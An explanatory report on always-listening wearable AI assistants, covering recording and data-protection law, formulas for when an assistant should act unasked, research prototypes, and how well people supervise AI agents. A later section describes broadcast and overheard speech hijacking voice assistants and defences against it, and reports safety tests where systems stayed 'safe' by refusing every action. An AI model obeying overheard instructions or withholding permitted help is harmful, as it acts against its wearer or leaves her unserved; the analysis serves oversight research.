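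Another German law applies before anyone is recorded. It bans the sale, and even the possession, of devices that are disguised as other objects or hidden in everyday ones, if they are particularly suited to and intended for secretly listening to people or taking their picture. In February 2017, the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this law against My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and an unsecured Bluetooth connection. Anyone nearby with a phone could connect to the doll and listen to the child. The agency took Cayla off the market and told parents to destroy any they had. That November, it also banned children's smartwatches that let parents listen in remotely, which some parents had used to eavesdrop on teachers.

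In August 2026, the agency saw no ground to ban Meta's glasses under the same law, according to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026). The glasses look like ordinary sunglasses, but the agency reasoned that their light makes recording noticeable. Hamburg's regulator came to the opposite conclusion about the light. HateAid, a German group that campaigns against digital violence, says that 61% of adults in its study did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, as Soares reports. HateAid is not a neutral source, since it wants a sales ban and has filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, but its result fits the webcam experiments.

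The agency's reasoning would be awkward for Apple if it brought Siri Recap to Germany, because the watch gives bystanders no signal. Apple would have to argue that the watch isn't disguised and isn't intended for secret listening. It could add that the wearer never hears the sound, whereas parents could listen through the banned watches. That is a reasonable defence, though a parent could still read a summary of what a teacher said.

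### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to how people use them, and it does little for bystanders. It bans software that infers people's emotions at work or school from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, "deployers" of such software must tell the people exposed to it, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A private wearer whose pendant estimated her friends' moods would therefore not have to tell them, and she may also be exempt from the GDPR.

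Article 14 of the Act also requires human oversight: companies must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. This is close to what the wearer of a proactive assistant needs. However, the requirement covers only high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess students, decide who gets welfare benefits or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. An assistant that summarises conversations, drafts emails or orders groceries is not normally classed as high-risk.

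An assistant could fall under the high-risk rules because of how it is used. Software that an employer used to rate staff from meeting summaries, for example, would probably be high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The postponement changes little for ordinary consumers, because Article 14 would not have covered their assistants anyway.

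### Why Siri Recap is missing from the EU

Apple says that Siri Recap and Live Rewind "will not initially be available in the EU" but gives no reason specific to them. Both features require Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, which Apple is also withholding from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Siri AI delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open their products to rivals.

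Apple says EU regulators interpret the law as requiring it to give any rival assistant nearly unlimited access to a phone, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. It proposed introducing an intermediary over 18 months that would let rivals use the same functions more safely, and says the Commission refused. This is Apple's account, and Apple has a commercial interest in the dispute.

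The missing assistant is enough to explain why the two features don't work on watches in the EU. Apple has not cited the GDPR, German recording law or bystanders' privacy as a reason, so the features' absence is not evidence that Apple thinks they would be illegal there.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain kept the GDPR, including its household exemption, in its own law after leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of Germany's section 201. Its interception laws protect calls and messages on their way through a network, and a person who secretly records a conversation in a café generally commits no crime. T3 (2026) reported in June that Apple's hold on Siri AI did not appear to affect Britain.

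A bystander there would therefore have to rely mostly on civil claims. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a woman in Oxfordshire sued a neighbour whose doorbell and security cameras could pick up conversations well beyond his property. The judge found that he had breached data protection law and considered the sound recording even more intrusive than the video, partly because people did not know that a doorbell could record them from so far away. A county court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would fit a microphone worn on the wrist.

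Unlike Germany, South Korea lets people record their own conversations without telling anyone, but it punishes recording other people's private conversations more harshly than almost any other country. Recording such a conversation, or using a device to listen to it, carries one to ten years in prison. In 2024, the country's Supreme Court held that a recording of a teacher's verbal abuse was inadmissible as evidence because the parent who had hidden the recorder in a child's bag was not part of the conversation. If a Korean court treated Siri Recap as a recorder, the wearer could summarise her chat with the barista, but summarising a conversation at the next table might expose her to prison. She would be relying on the watch to tell the two conversations apart, which it does badly.

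South Korea has also regulated wearable cameras directly since 2023. A business that films people in public with a wearable device, such as glasses or a watch, must make the filming obvious with a light, sound or sign. It may then film, within reasonable limits, people who could tell they were being filmed and did not object. This is close to the presumed consent that Takhshid proposed for the US. But the rule covers images but not sound, and it applies only to businesses, so someone wearing camera glasses for personal use does not have to follow it.

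## How an assistant decides to act without being asked

Recording and data protection laws mostly govern what a device captures and keeps. A proactive assistant must also infer from what it captures whether its wearer wants help she hasn't asked for.

Suppose a woman wearing a listening pendant is having lunch with a friend, who suggests trying a new Thai restaurant on Friday. "We should!" she says. Her assistant has access to her calendar and a booking app. It could stay silent, offer to book a table, prepare a booking for her to approve, or book one without asking. She might be delighted if it booked the table, but she might also have agreed only to be polite.

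### From a remark to a booking

The assistant repeats the same steps all day:

1. *Sense.* The pendant picks up the conversation, and software transcribes it.
2. *Infer the situation.* A language model combines the transcript with stored information, such as the woman's calendar, and concludes that two people are discussing dinner on Friday.
3. *Estimate whether she wants help.* The model gives this a probability or a score.
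4. *Choose a response.* The assistant stays silent, makes a suggestion, prepares something or acts.
5. *Call a tool.* If it acts, it sends other software a structured request, which here needs a restaurant, a date, a time and a number of people.

Predicting what a user will do is different from deciding to help her do it. In *Proactive Computing*, a survey of the field, Lee (2026) treats this difference as the central problem. An assistant could be 95% sure that a user will eat out on Friday and still have no good reason to book a table, because she may prefer to choose the restaurant herself.

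A wearer can also set a trigger in advance, for example by telling the assistant to order coffee whenever she mentions running low. She did ask for the order, but perhaps months ago. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that stored preferences and permissions can authorise actions long after they stop matching what the user wants. If she gives up coffee and complains to a friend that there's none in the house, the old instruction still applies.

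### How sure the assistant should be

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz worked out how sure an assistant should be before it acts. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The version he described learned initially from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

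Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when she wants it, compared with doing nothing, and *H* the harm of acting when she doesn't. Acting then brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. It is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Adding *p* × *H* to both sides gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the assistant should act only if

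*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Horvitz's version assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the assistant acts and whether the user wants it to. *B* and *H* are differences between those values, so both versions give the same result.

If an unwanted booking does 6 units of harm and a wanted one brings 4 units of benefit, the threshold is 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6. The table applies the formula, with made-up values, to three things the assistant could do after the lunch conversation.

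| Response | Harm if unwanted | Benefit if wanted | Better than silence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether to book a table | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Book a table she can cancel for free | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Book a table with a non-refundable deposit | 36 | 4 | 0.9 |

The deposit raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 because the woman can no longer limit the harm by cancelling. For the same reason, the threshold should be higher for sending an email than for drafting one.

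Passing the threshold means that acting is better than staying silent, but asking may be better still. If the probability is 0.7, making the free booking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6, or 1.0, on average, while asking is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1, or 1.8. Horvitz therefore added a second threshold. With these numbers, the assistant should stay silent below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and about 0.83, and book without asking above that. For the booking with a deposit, the upper threshold is about 0.97, so the assistant should almost always ask before booking.

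LookOut let its users change these values or set the thresholds directly. The right values also depend on the situation, since an interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else.

The formula is sound, but the result depends on whose harm it includes. Horvitz counted only harm to the user, which was reasonable for a program that opened a calendar on one person's screen. An assistant that speaks up at lunch also interrupts the friend. If the interruption harms the friend by 3 units, the harm of the unwanted free booking rises from 6 to 9 and the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.69. A company that earns a commission on bookings would have a reason to leave the friend out of the calculation and to underestimate the harm to the wearer.

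### Why an accurate assistant can still be a nuisance

An assistant has many chances to interrupt during a day, but its wearer wants help at very few of them. Suppose it evaluates 2,000 moments in a day and she wants help at 20. If it detects 90% of those 20, it makes 18 useful interventions. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also intervenes at 99 of the other 1,980 moments, so about 85% of its interventions are unwanted.

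This assistant makes the right decision at 95% of the 2,000 moments, compared with 99% for an assistant that never acts.

With the values for the free booking, the 18 useful actions bring 72 units of benefit and the 99 unwanted ones do 594 units of harm, so the wearer would be much better off without the assistant. Even if it only asks questions, the harm exceeds the benefit, at 99 units to 54. To break even, it would need a false alarm rate of about 2.7% for questions and 0.6% for bookings.

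Detecting more of the moments when the wearer wants help would barely improve things, because the assistant misses only two. Halving the false alarms would spare her about 50 interruptions. Wake word errors add up in a similar way, but a wake word gives the device a specific sound to check for. A proactive assistant has to recognise a wish that the wearer may never have expressed.

### ContextAgent's five-point score

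Researchers have begun to measure how well language models make this decision. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for devices such as smart glasses and earphones. One model describes what the camera sees, and another transcribes speech. A language model combines this information with phone notifications and a profile of the wearer, then rates the need for help from 1 to 5. If the rating is 3 or higher, the assistant plans which tools to use and runs them without asking. For example, if the wearer reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left, the assistant can look up the next bus and check other transport.

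The team tested it on 1,000 written situations covering nine parts of daily life, such as work and casual conversation. People wrote the first 200, and language models generated the rest, which people then checked. The best version decided correctly whether to help in 89.4% of the test cases. It missed a need for help in 1.3% and intervened wrongly in 9.1%.

These percentages are shares of all the cases, including those where help was appropriate, so they understate how often a system intervenes when it should stay silent. One competing system missed a need for help in 41% of the cases, so help was needed in at least 41%. ContextAgent must therefore have intervened in at least 15% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. At that rate, it would make about 300 unwanted interventions in the imaginary day of 2,000 moments. There would probably be fewer in real life, because most moments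 are less eventful than the situations people write for a test, but the 89.4% figure gives little idea of what living with the assistant would be like.

ContextAgent was also much better at choosing when to help than at getting the details right. It filled in its tool requests without a mistake in only 46% of the cases the team scored for this. An assistant could recognize that the woman wants a table on Friday and still book it for the wrong time.

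When the researchers removed the wearer's personal profile from another version, its accuracy in deciding whether to help fell from 87% to 81%, and from 83% to 72% on a smaller set of cases with real video and sound. This supports Tony Fadell's argument about the value of context.

### ProAgent in daily life

Much of the same team later built *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system that people could wear outside the laboratory. It combines smart glasses with a phone and a server. Running a camera all day would drain the battery, so ProAgent relies mostly on low-power sensors that track location, movement and sound. It normally takes a picture once a minute. If the wearer starts moving or comes near a place such as a shop or station, it takes one every five seconds until the model predicts that she doesn't need help.

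Before showing anything, ProAgent also compares successive pictures to see whether the wearer is looking steadily at something or just walking past, and it discards suggestions that resemble recent ones.

To test ProAgent, 20 volunteers in five cities recorded 92 hours of their lives, then watched the recordings and marked when they would have accepted help. This is better evidence of what people want than asking a language model. ProAgent's decisions were up to 27.7% more accurate than those of rival methods its developers had adapted for the task, and it made up to 20.5% fewer false detections.

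Switching off ProAgent's final checks nearly doubled the number of reminders but hardly changed its F1, a standard score that combines missed needs with false alarms. A company that relied on that score could therefore choose the version without these checks and not notice that it interrupts people almost twice as often.

ProAgent's mistakes show that whether an assistant should act depends on the wearer's preferences and habits. It compared prices for a participant who wanted this only for expensive items, and gave bus times at stops that people rarely used. Learning from spoken complaints about such errors reduced false detections by 5.8%, but the wearer can complain only after a mistake has happened.

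The same 20 people also rated ProAgent's suggestions for real situations that the prototype had recorded. Three-quarters found them useful, the same share said they were not intrusive, and 85% were willing to use the system in daily life. These results are encouraging, but the group was small and consisted of students and researchers with an average age of 24, 90% of whom had never used a proactive assistant. Rating suggestions is also easier than receiving them throughout the day. Most of the help they praised was information, such as train times or discounts, so a mistake would have done little harm.

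They also complained that rival systems often asked whether they needed help instead of helping. This complicates the idea that an uncertain assistant should ask. A question is a small nuisance compared with a wrong booking, but if the assistant could show the train times straight away, asking first adds another interruption.

### A small model that decides when to give a hint

The conversation assistant in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (October 2026) has a much narrower job. At every pause, it decides whether to show the wearer a hint of one to three words, such as a name she is trying to remember.

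Earlier systems used one model to make this decision and another to write the hint. The new system does both with one small model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and this one makes its decision partway through. If no hint is needed, it stops there. Otherwise, it continues through the remaining layers and writes the hint. This design saves a good deal of computing, which matters for a device that makes this decision thousands of times a day.

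The researchers tested it on 28,058 pauses in written dialogues, about 12% of which called for a hint. Its false alarm rate was 2.9% or 3.6%, depending on the layer at which it decided. They also tested the older design, which uses a separate decision model. That model found 84% of the moments that called for a hint and had a false alarm rate of 3.5%. The older design gave 3,682 hints, 23.5% of them when it should have stayed silent.

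That may be tolerable for a word on a screen, but it depends on how often people want hints. On the imaginary day, the wearer wants help at 1% of moments rather than 12%. A model with the same error rates would then give about 17 useful hints and about 70 needless ones, so roughly 80% of its hints would be unwanted.

The developer can make the assistant more cautious by raising its threshold. With the older design, reducing the false alarm rate to 1% increased the share of hints that exactly matched the expected answer from 24% to 30%. But the share of needed hints that the assistant got exactly right fell from 26% to 21%. Exact matching is a strict test because it counts good synonyms as wrong.

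A developer also can't set one threshold and keep it when the model changes. Across six models, the threshold that produced a 2% false alarm rate varied by more than a factor of three. A score of 0.6 from one model may mean something quite different from 0.6 from another, but Horvitz's formula needs a real probability. An ordinary software update could therefore make an assistant act unasked much more often, even if nobody intended it to.

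The biggest weakness of these tests is that language models generated the main set of dialogues and labeled the moments that called for a hint. The labels therefore reflect a model's estimate of when help would be useful, not when a person wanted it. On recordings of real meetings, the trained model did about as well as a simple method that used only observable facts about the conversation, so it isn't clear how much the model has learned about when people want help.

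### VisionClaw waits for a request

VisionClaw, the research prototype on Meta's glasses, starts a task only when the wearer asks aloud, so it doesn't have to infer whether anyone wants its help. It therefore gives some idea of which difficulties remain without that problem.

The four researchers who wore the device used it for about 26 hours in total, spread over 55 days of individual use. Each made about ten requests a day, most often to look something up, and 39% of requests used the camera. A typical response took 12 seconds. On average, one request led to 3.2 actions by the software, such as opening a web page or changing a file, and the longest chain had 27 actions. A wearer who makes a spoken request wants a result but has not approved each step the software takes to produce it.

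Liu and colleagues found that the wearers were happy to delegate minor tasks while walking or brushing their teeth. They did not trust the glasses to make purchases or email important contacts unless they could check the details on a screen first. The glasses also gave too little feedback, so wearers sometimes couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed.

In the laboratory test, people completed 85% of tasks successfully with VisionClaw. They completed 98% when the glasses could only answer questions and they had to do the tasks themselves on a phone. The test had only 12 participants, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the failures with VisionClaw came from taking notes on a printed receipt, where it often misread the small print and succeeded only 58% of the time.

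Waiting for a request gives bystanders less protection. One wearer had a casual conversation without planning to record it, realised it was valuable, and said "save this conversation to memory". VisionClaw could save it because it had been listening all along. As with Live Rewind, the request came after the other person had spoken. The researchers also note that people may feel differently about glasses that might be recording them than about glasses whose AI might be identifying them and looking them up.

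These results come from the people who built the system, who knew its faults and had good reason to be patient with it. Even so, the results suggest that requiring a spoken request is a good safeguard against unwanted help, though the assistant can still get a requested task wrong.

### When somebody else gives the instruction

Requiring an assistant to wait for a request is a safeguard only if the request comes from the wearer. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Viewers' Google Home speakers activated and began reading aloud Wikipedia's article about the burger. Pranksters quickly edited the article to list cyanide as an ingredient. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement, but Burger King then released new versions that activated them again.

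The speakers correctly detected the wake phrase and a clear question, but both came from an actor on television. The result was harmless because the speakers only read out some text. An assistant that can spend money or unlock a door could do more damage if it responded to a television in the same way.

Language models broaden the problem because they usually receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, so they can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. For an assistant with a microphone and camera, that material includes overheard conversations, broadcasts, posters and notes. The assistant can be misled by accident, as when a father tells his son to turn off the lights without knowing that a visitor's glasses are listening.

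Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, argue that voice assistants now understand words much better than they judge whether to act on them. They cite a test in which a model chose the correct tool for 96–97% of ordinary commands. When a different speaker gave the same command and the model should have ignored it, the model stayed silent only 1% of the time.

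One proposal is to add a separate check between understanding a command and carrying it out. The check considers whether the speaker was addressing the assistant, who was speaking, how clearly the assistant heard the words, whether its tools are reliable, whether the speaker had finished, and how much harm a mistake would do. The assistant can then act, wait, ask or stay silent. For example, if someone says "fifty, sorry, fifteen," an assistant that doesn't wait for the end of the sentence will act on the wrong number.

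Several of these conditions have to hold at once. If an assistant is 99% sure that it heard "unlock the door" but only 50% sure that anyone was talking to it, the probability that it should unlock the door is at most 50%. Better speech recognition would not raise that limit. As in Horvitz's formula, the check also requires more certainty for actions that are harmful if mistaken or hard to undo.

In tests on recorded audio, including recordings from wearable devices, the assistant acted on 41% of speech meant for other people without this check and 7–10% with it. With the check, it still carried out 83–85% of genuine requests, assuming that people answered its questions successfully. This is a large improvement, but the assistant would still make too many mistakes to control a front door. An assistant that overheard 20 remarks meant for other people in a day and acted on 7% of them would make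 more than one mistake a day.

An assistant can also be too cautious to be useful. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out 17 scenes in a home, including speech from a television, instructions on a screen and conversations between people. In 14, the right response was not to act. The researchers judged that simple detectors, such as one that responds to a keyword, would have acted in all 17. Most of the AI systems they tested made few or no unsafe decisions, but took none of the three actions needed. Every one of them missed a real fall. Seventeen scenes are too few to estimate error rates, but they show how an assistant could score well on a safety test by doing nothing.

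Other defences use the sound itself. A device can ignore known advertisements, as Amazon's Echo does, or check whether the voice belongs to its wearer. Several microphones can also help it locate the speaker. Latif and colleagues describe a smart-glasses system in which this raised the share of other people's speech that the software correctly rejected from 85.4% to 93.9%. For written text, the developer can have the assistant treat whatever it reads as information and never as a command. Models don't follow such rules perfectly, so it is also sensible to require the wearer's confirmation for consequential actions, such as purchases. The wearer can then refuse if the assistant has mistaken someone else's words for the wearer's instruction.

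These defences are harder to apply to a proactive assistant, which often relies on other people's speech to be useful. If a friend asks the woman at lunch, "Can you send me those photos?", the friend is talking to her and not instructing the pendant. But the woman may want the pendant to send them, and an assistant that ignored everyone else's voice would miss the request. A safer design would treat the friend's words as evidence of what the woman might want, but require her agreement before sending anything.

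To act without being asked, an assistant has to know who said what. Siri Recap leaves out speakers' identities to protect bystanders, which does no harm as long as it only writes summaries. If Apple later let Siri act on those summaries unprompted, Siri could have trouble telling the wearer's promises from those of a stranger at the next table.

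## Whether a wearer can supervise an assistant that starts on its own

Suppose the pendant books the Thai restaurant for Friday while the woman is still at lunch. If she had asked for a table, she would notice if the booking was for the wrong evening or, after a while, if there was no booking at all. But she never asked, so she has no request to compare the booking with, and she may not know it exists.

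This makes each part of oversight harder:

- *Knowing what the assistant is doing.* A confirmation arrives on her phone with a dozen other notifications while she is talking. She might first learn of the booking when the restaurant charges her for not turning up.
- *Understanding it.* She has to work out why the assistant thought she wanted a table. It took "We should!" as agreement, but she can discover that only if it kept some record of the remark.
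- *Stopping it in time.* Software can make a booking in seconds, and she isn't waiting for it as she would be after a request.
- *Reversing it.* She can cancel a free booking. If the assistant also sent her friend an invitation, she has to explain to the friend that she doesn't want to go.

She could try to make up for this by monitoring the assistant. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people monitor systems, and the results are discouraging.

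### Watching a machine that usually works

During the war, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist in Cambridge, built a test to find out and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and at least a quarter in each of the next three. The jumps were easy to see, but they made up fewer than 1% of the pointer's movements, and people's attention drifted.

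In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, described a related problem. A designer automates a process because people are unreliable, then relies on a person to step in when the automation fails. That person gets little practice at the work and has to take over when it is most difficult. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information than a person, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. Similarly, a wearer whose assistant has run her calendar for a year may no longer know what should be in it.

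People are especially bad at monitoring automation when they have something else to do. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. The problem did not appear when they had only the engines to watch. In a later review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

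A wearer almost always has something else to do. Apple says Siri Recap takes notes "so you can stay present in the moment", and other companies make similar promises. A wearer who kept watching her assistant would lose the benefit she bought it for.

### How often people check AI agents

Few people have used a proactive assistant for long, so there is hardly any data on how wearers supervise one. The closest evidence comes from people who use AI agents for programming.

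One such agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks permission before taking many of these actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

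Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't harm their own files, and people protecting their own work would probably be more careful. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over the session, because it was just as artificial at the start. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

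People do push back when the question is about what they want. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though some may have changed their minds rather than spotted a mistake. This is still encouraging for a wearer, because "Do you want to have dinner there on Friday?" is more like a plan than a request to run a command.

An earlier Anthropic study measured how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, the technology site The Decoder reported, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started intervening when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise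 an agent, as long as they can see what it is doing.

Hurry can also lead people to approve requests without much thought. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, often did so because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

Even people who do check may not find the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills worked on six short tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the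 tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants readily noticed failures that the checks exposed. In the task immediately after such a failure, they also fixed half of the hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The number of tasks is small, but the drop suggests that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly.

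Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had really performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may account for some of the rise, but learning about one's mistakes probably helps. A wearer who never hears about her assistant's mistakes doesn't get that feedback.

### What carries over from the desk to the wrist

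Habitual approval and confidence in work that looks finished probably both carry over to wearables, since neither has much to do with programming. A restaurant's confirmation is like the automatic checks in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. It proves that the woman has a table, which is easy to mistake for proof that the assistant did the right thing.

Programmers have an easier job supervising in other ways. They asked for the work, can reread the instructions, can test the result, and can usually restore an earlier version. People who use web agents can often watch them work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites OpenAI's Operator, which let users take control of the browser mid-task. A pendant that books a table has no browser window for its wearer to watch.

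When an assistant starts on its own, the wearer will usually see only the result, if she sees anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work. If that is right, a wearer who reads a list of completed actions each evening will miss some errors and find others too late to stop them.

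But a wearer has one large advantage, because she knows better than anyone else whether she wanted dinner on Friday. Judging code takes skill, and in the programming experiment beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects while advanced programmers fixed 57%. A wearer needs almost no skill to judge a booking, so she will probably recognise an unwanted one as a mistake if she looks at it, but it is harder to ensure that she looks.

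All of this is extrapolation, because researchers have barely started to study how people oversee AI in wearables. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people do it in ordinary work.

### A device with little or no screen

A watch can show a few lines of text, and a pendant or an earphone can show none. The device can describe its actions aloud, but checking them by ear is slow. A 120-word email takes about 48 seconds to hear at a normal speaking pace and about half a minute to read silently. A reader can also go straight to the recipient's name instead of waiting to hear it. A wearer who is talking with a friend can't follow the conversation while the device speaks, and if the sound comes from a loudspeaker, the friend hears the email too.

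The device could give a shorter report, such as "I emailed Anna about Friday". This takes two seconds but leaves out what the email said and which Anna received it. To find out, the wearer has to check her phone, as VisionClaw's wearers wanted to do before a purchase or an important email. Checking is sensible, but one reason for wearing the glasses was to avoid using the phone.

A wearer can even lose track of whether the device is on. A CNN reporter tested Siri Recap for several weeks, and IT Brief republished her account as *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026). Because the feature stayed on until she turned it off, she accidentally captured private conversations she didn't want summarised. This happened even though she had chosen to turn it on and was paying unusually close attention to it for her review.

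### Thirteen minutes a day

Checking also takes time. If an assistant takes 40 unprompted actions a day and the wearer spends 20 seconds on each, checking takes her about 13 minutes a day. Over a year that is about 81 hours, or two working weeks. The checks would also interrupt her every 24 minutes, on average, in a 16-hour day, unless she saved them for later.

Twenty seconds is enough to compare a booking with a calendar, but not to read an email carefully. If each action saves the wearer a minute, a twenty-second check uses a third of the time saved. For very small tasks, such as adding dish soap to a shopping list, the check may take longer than the task.

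Whether checking every action is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one action in 20 is wrong, the wearer has two mistakes to find each day and spends 6 minutes and 40 seconds checking for each one. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, she has one mistake to find every 25 days and spends more than five and a half hours checking for it.

Those figures assume that she catches every mistake. If she caught only 39%, as the programmers did, finding each mistake at the lower error rate would take her about 14 hours. She might do worse, because people are bad at noticing rare events. As an assistant becomes more reliable, its wearer has less reason to check it and is less likely to notice when it fails.

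### The case for not watching

Someone who employs a human assistant checks a restaurant booking after it is made, complains if it is wrong, and after a few good months stops thinking about it. Few people would spend five and a half hours supervising an AI assistant to prevent one unwanted purchase of dish soap. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turns a person from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

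People also adjust their checking to the stakes. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and several said they knowingly let unimportant work through without checking it closely. One would not directly use the AI's output for "high-priority or high-value" tasks. This seems like good judgement, although others admitted that when they were busy, they might not realise they had stopped checking.

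For low-stakes actions, a wearer could check a sample. If she looks at one action in five, chosen at random, she spends 2 minutes and 40 seconds a day instead of 13 minutes. A mistake the assistant makes once a day, such as ordering the wrong kind of milk, then has a 79% chance of appearing in her sample within a week. A mistake it makes only once has an 80% chance of being left out. Sampling is therefore a good way to supervise shopping lists but a poor one for emails, where one bad message may do lasting harm. An evening review is also limited, because it works only for actions she can still undo by then.

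So it would be unreasonable to demand that wearers watch everything. But the comparison with a human assistant overstates how far they can trust software. A human assistant can be fired and will usually ask about an instruction that seems odd. A person's habits also change slowly, while an update can change a software assistant's behavior overnight, so a wearer's trust in one version may not be justified for the next.

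The wearer can also ask a human assistant why he booked the table, and he can tell her what he heard. A device that keeps only a short summary of what it heard may not be able to give her a good explanation.

### Mistakes that a wearer can miss

Siri Recap doesn't act on its notes, but an assistant that did would need similar notes. Tests of Siri Recap therefore give some idea of the mistakes such an assistant might act on.

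The CNN reporter found that a summary of a private conversation with her husband got an important health detail wrong. Another summary placed her at music trivia when she was at a karaoke party. When a friend told her about an acquaintance helping to produce a musical in Los Angeles, Siri Recap recorded that the reporter was producing it. Siri Recap also summarised dialogue from television and a video game, and the Siri app presented these summaries the same way as real conversations, according to IT Brief. The Verge's Victoria Song also found that her watch described TikTok videos as part of her life.

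Both reporters caught these errors because they remembered what had happened. Six days later, a wearer might not be sure whether the plan to move to Lisbon came from a cousin or a video. By then, an assistant that acts on its own might have set up a flight alert, which would look like a thoughtful response to something she had forgotten saying.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Bergmann reports that Siri Recap's 16 bullet points on Apple's earnings call left out the new folding iPhone, as well as the supply shortages and memory prices that came up several times. Natalie Lung, who ran the test, could find these gaps because the earnings call was public, but almost no other conversation has a public record.

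A wearer is least able to check an assistant's account of a conversation when she didn't hear it herself. If Joseph Cox's watch got something wrong about the strangers in the café, he couldn't have caught the mistake from memory.

The recaps were also useful at times. One reminded the CNN reporter of a detail she wanted for a story, and another prompted her to text a friend about a musician she had recommended. She showed a meeting summary to a colleague who had missed the meeting, and the colleague said it gave a good gist. This suggests the summary was helpful, though someone who wasn't at the meeting can't easily judge what the summary got wrong.

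None of these reporters counted how many summaries were accurate, so their tests don't provide an error rate, and Apple may improve the software before releasing it widely. But some of the difficulty would remain even with better software, because people need a recap most when they have forgotten the conversation and can't tell whether the recap is right.

### Remembering a simulated year

In *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well software answers questions about long records of daily conversation. Their test, LifeDialBench, has two parts. One is based on a week of video that six people recorded from their own point of view. The researchers tried to transcribe the sound, but speech recognition worked so poorly in noisy everyday surroundings that they had a language model write dialogues from descriptions of the events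 instead. The other part follows an invented person through a year of simulated conversations with family, friends and colleagues.

Together, the two parts have about 3,500 questions. Some are about what happened, a detail of an event, or when it happened, and others require the software to combine several events. The software has to answer each question using only what it had stored by that point in the week or year, as a real assistant would.

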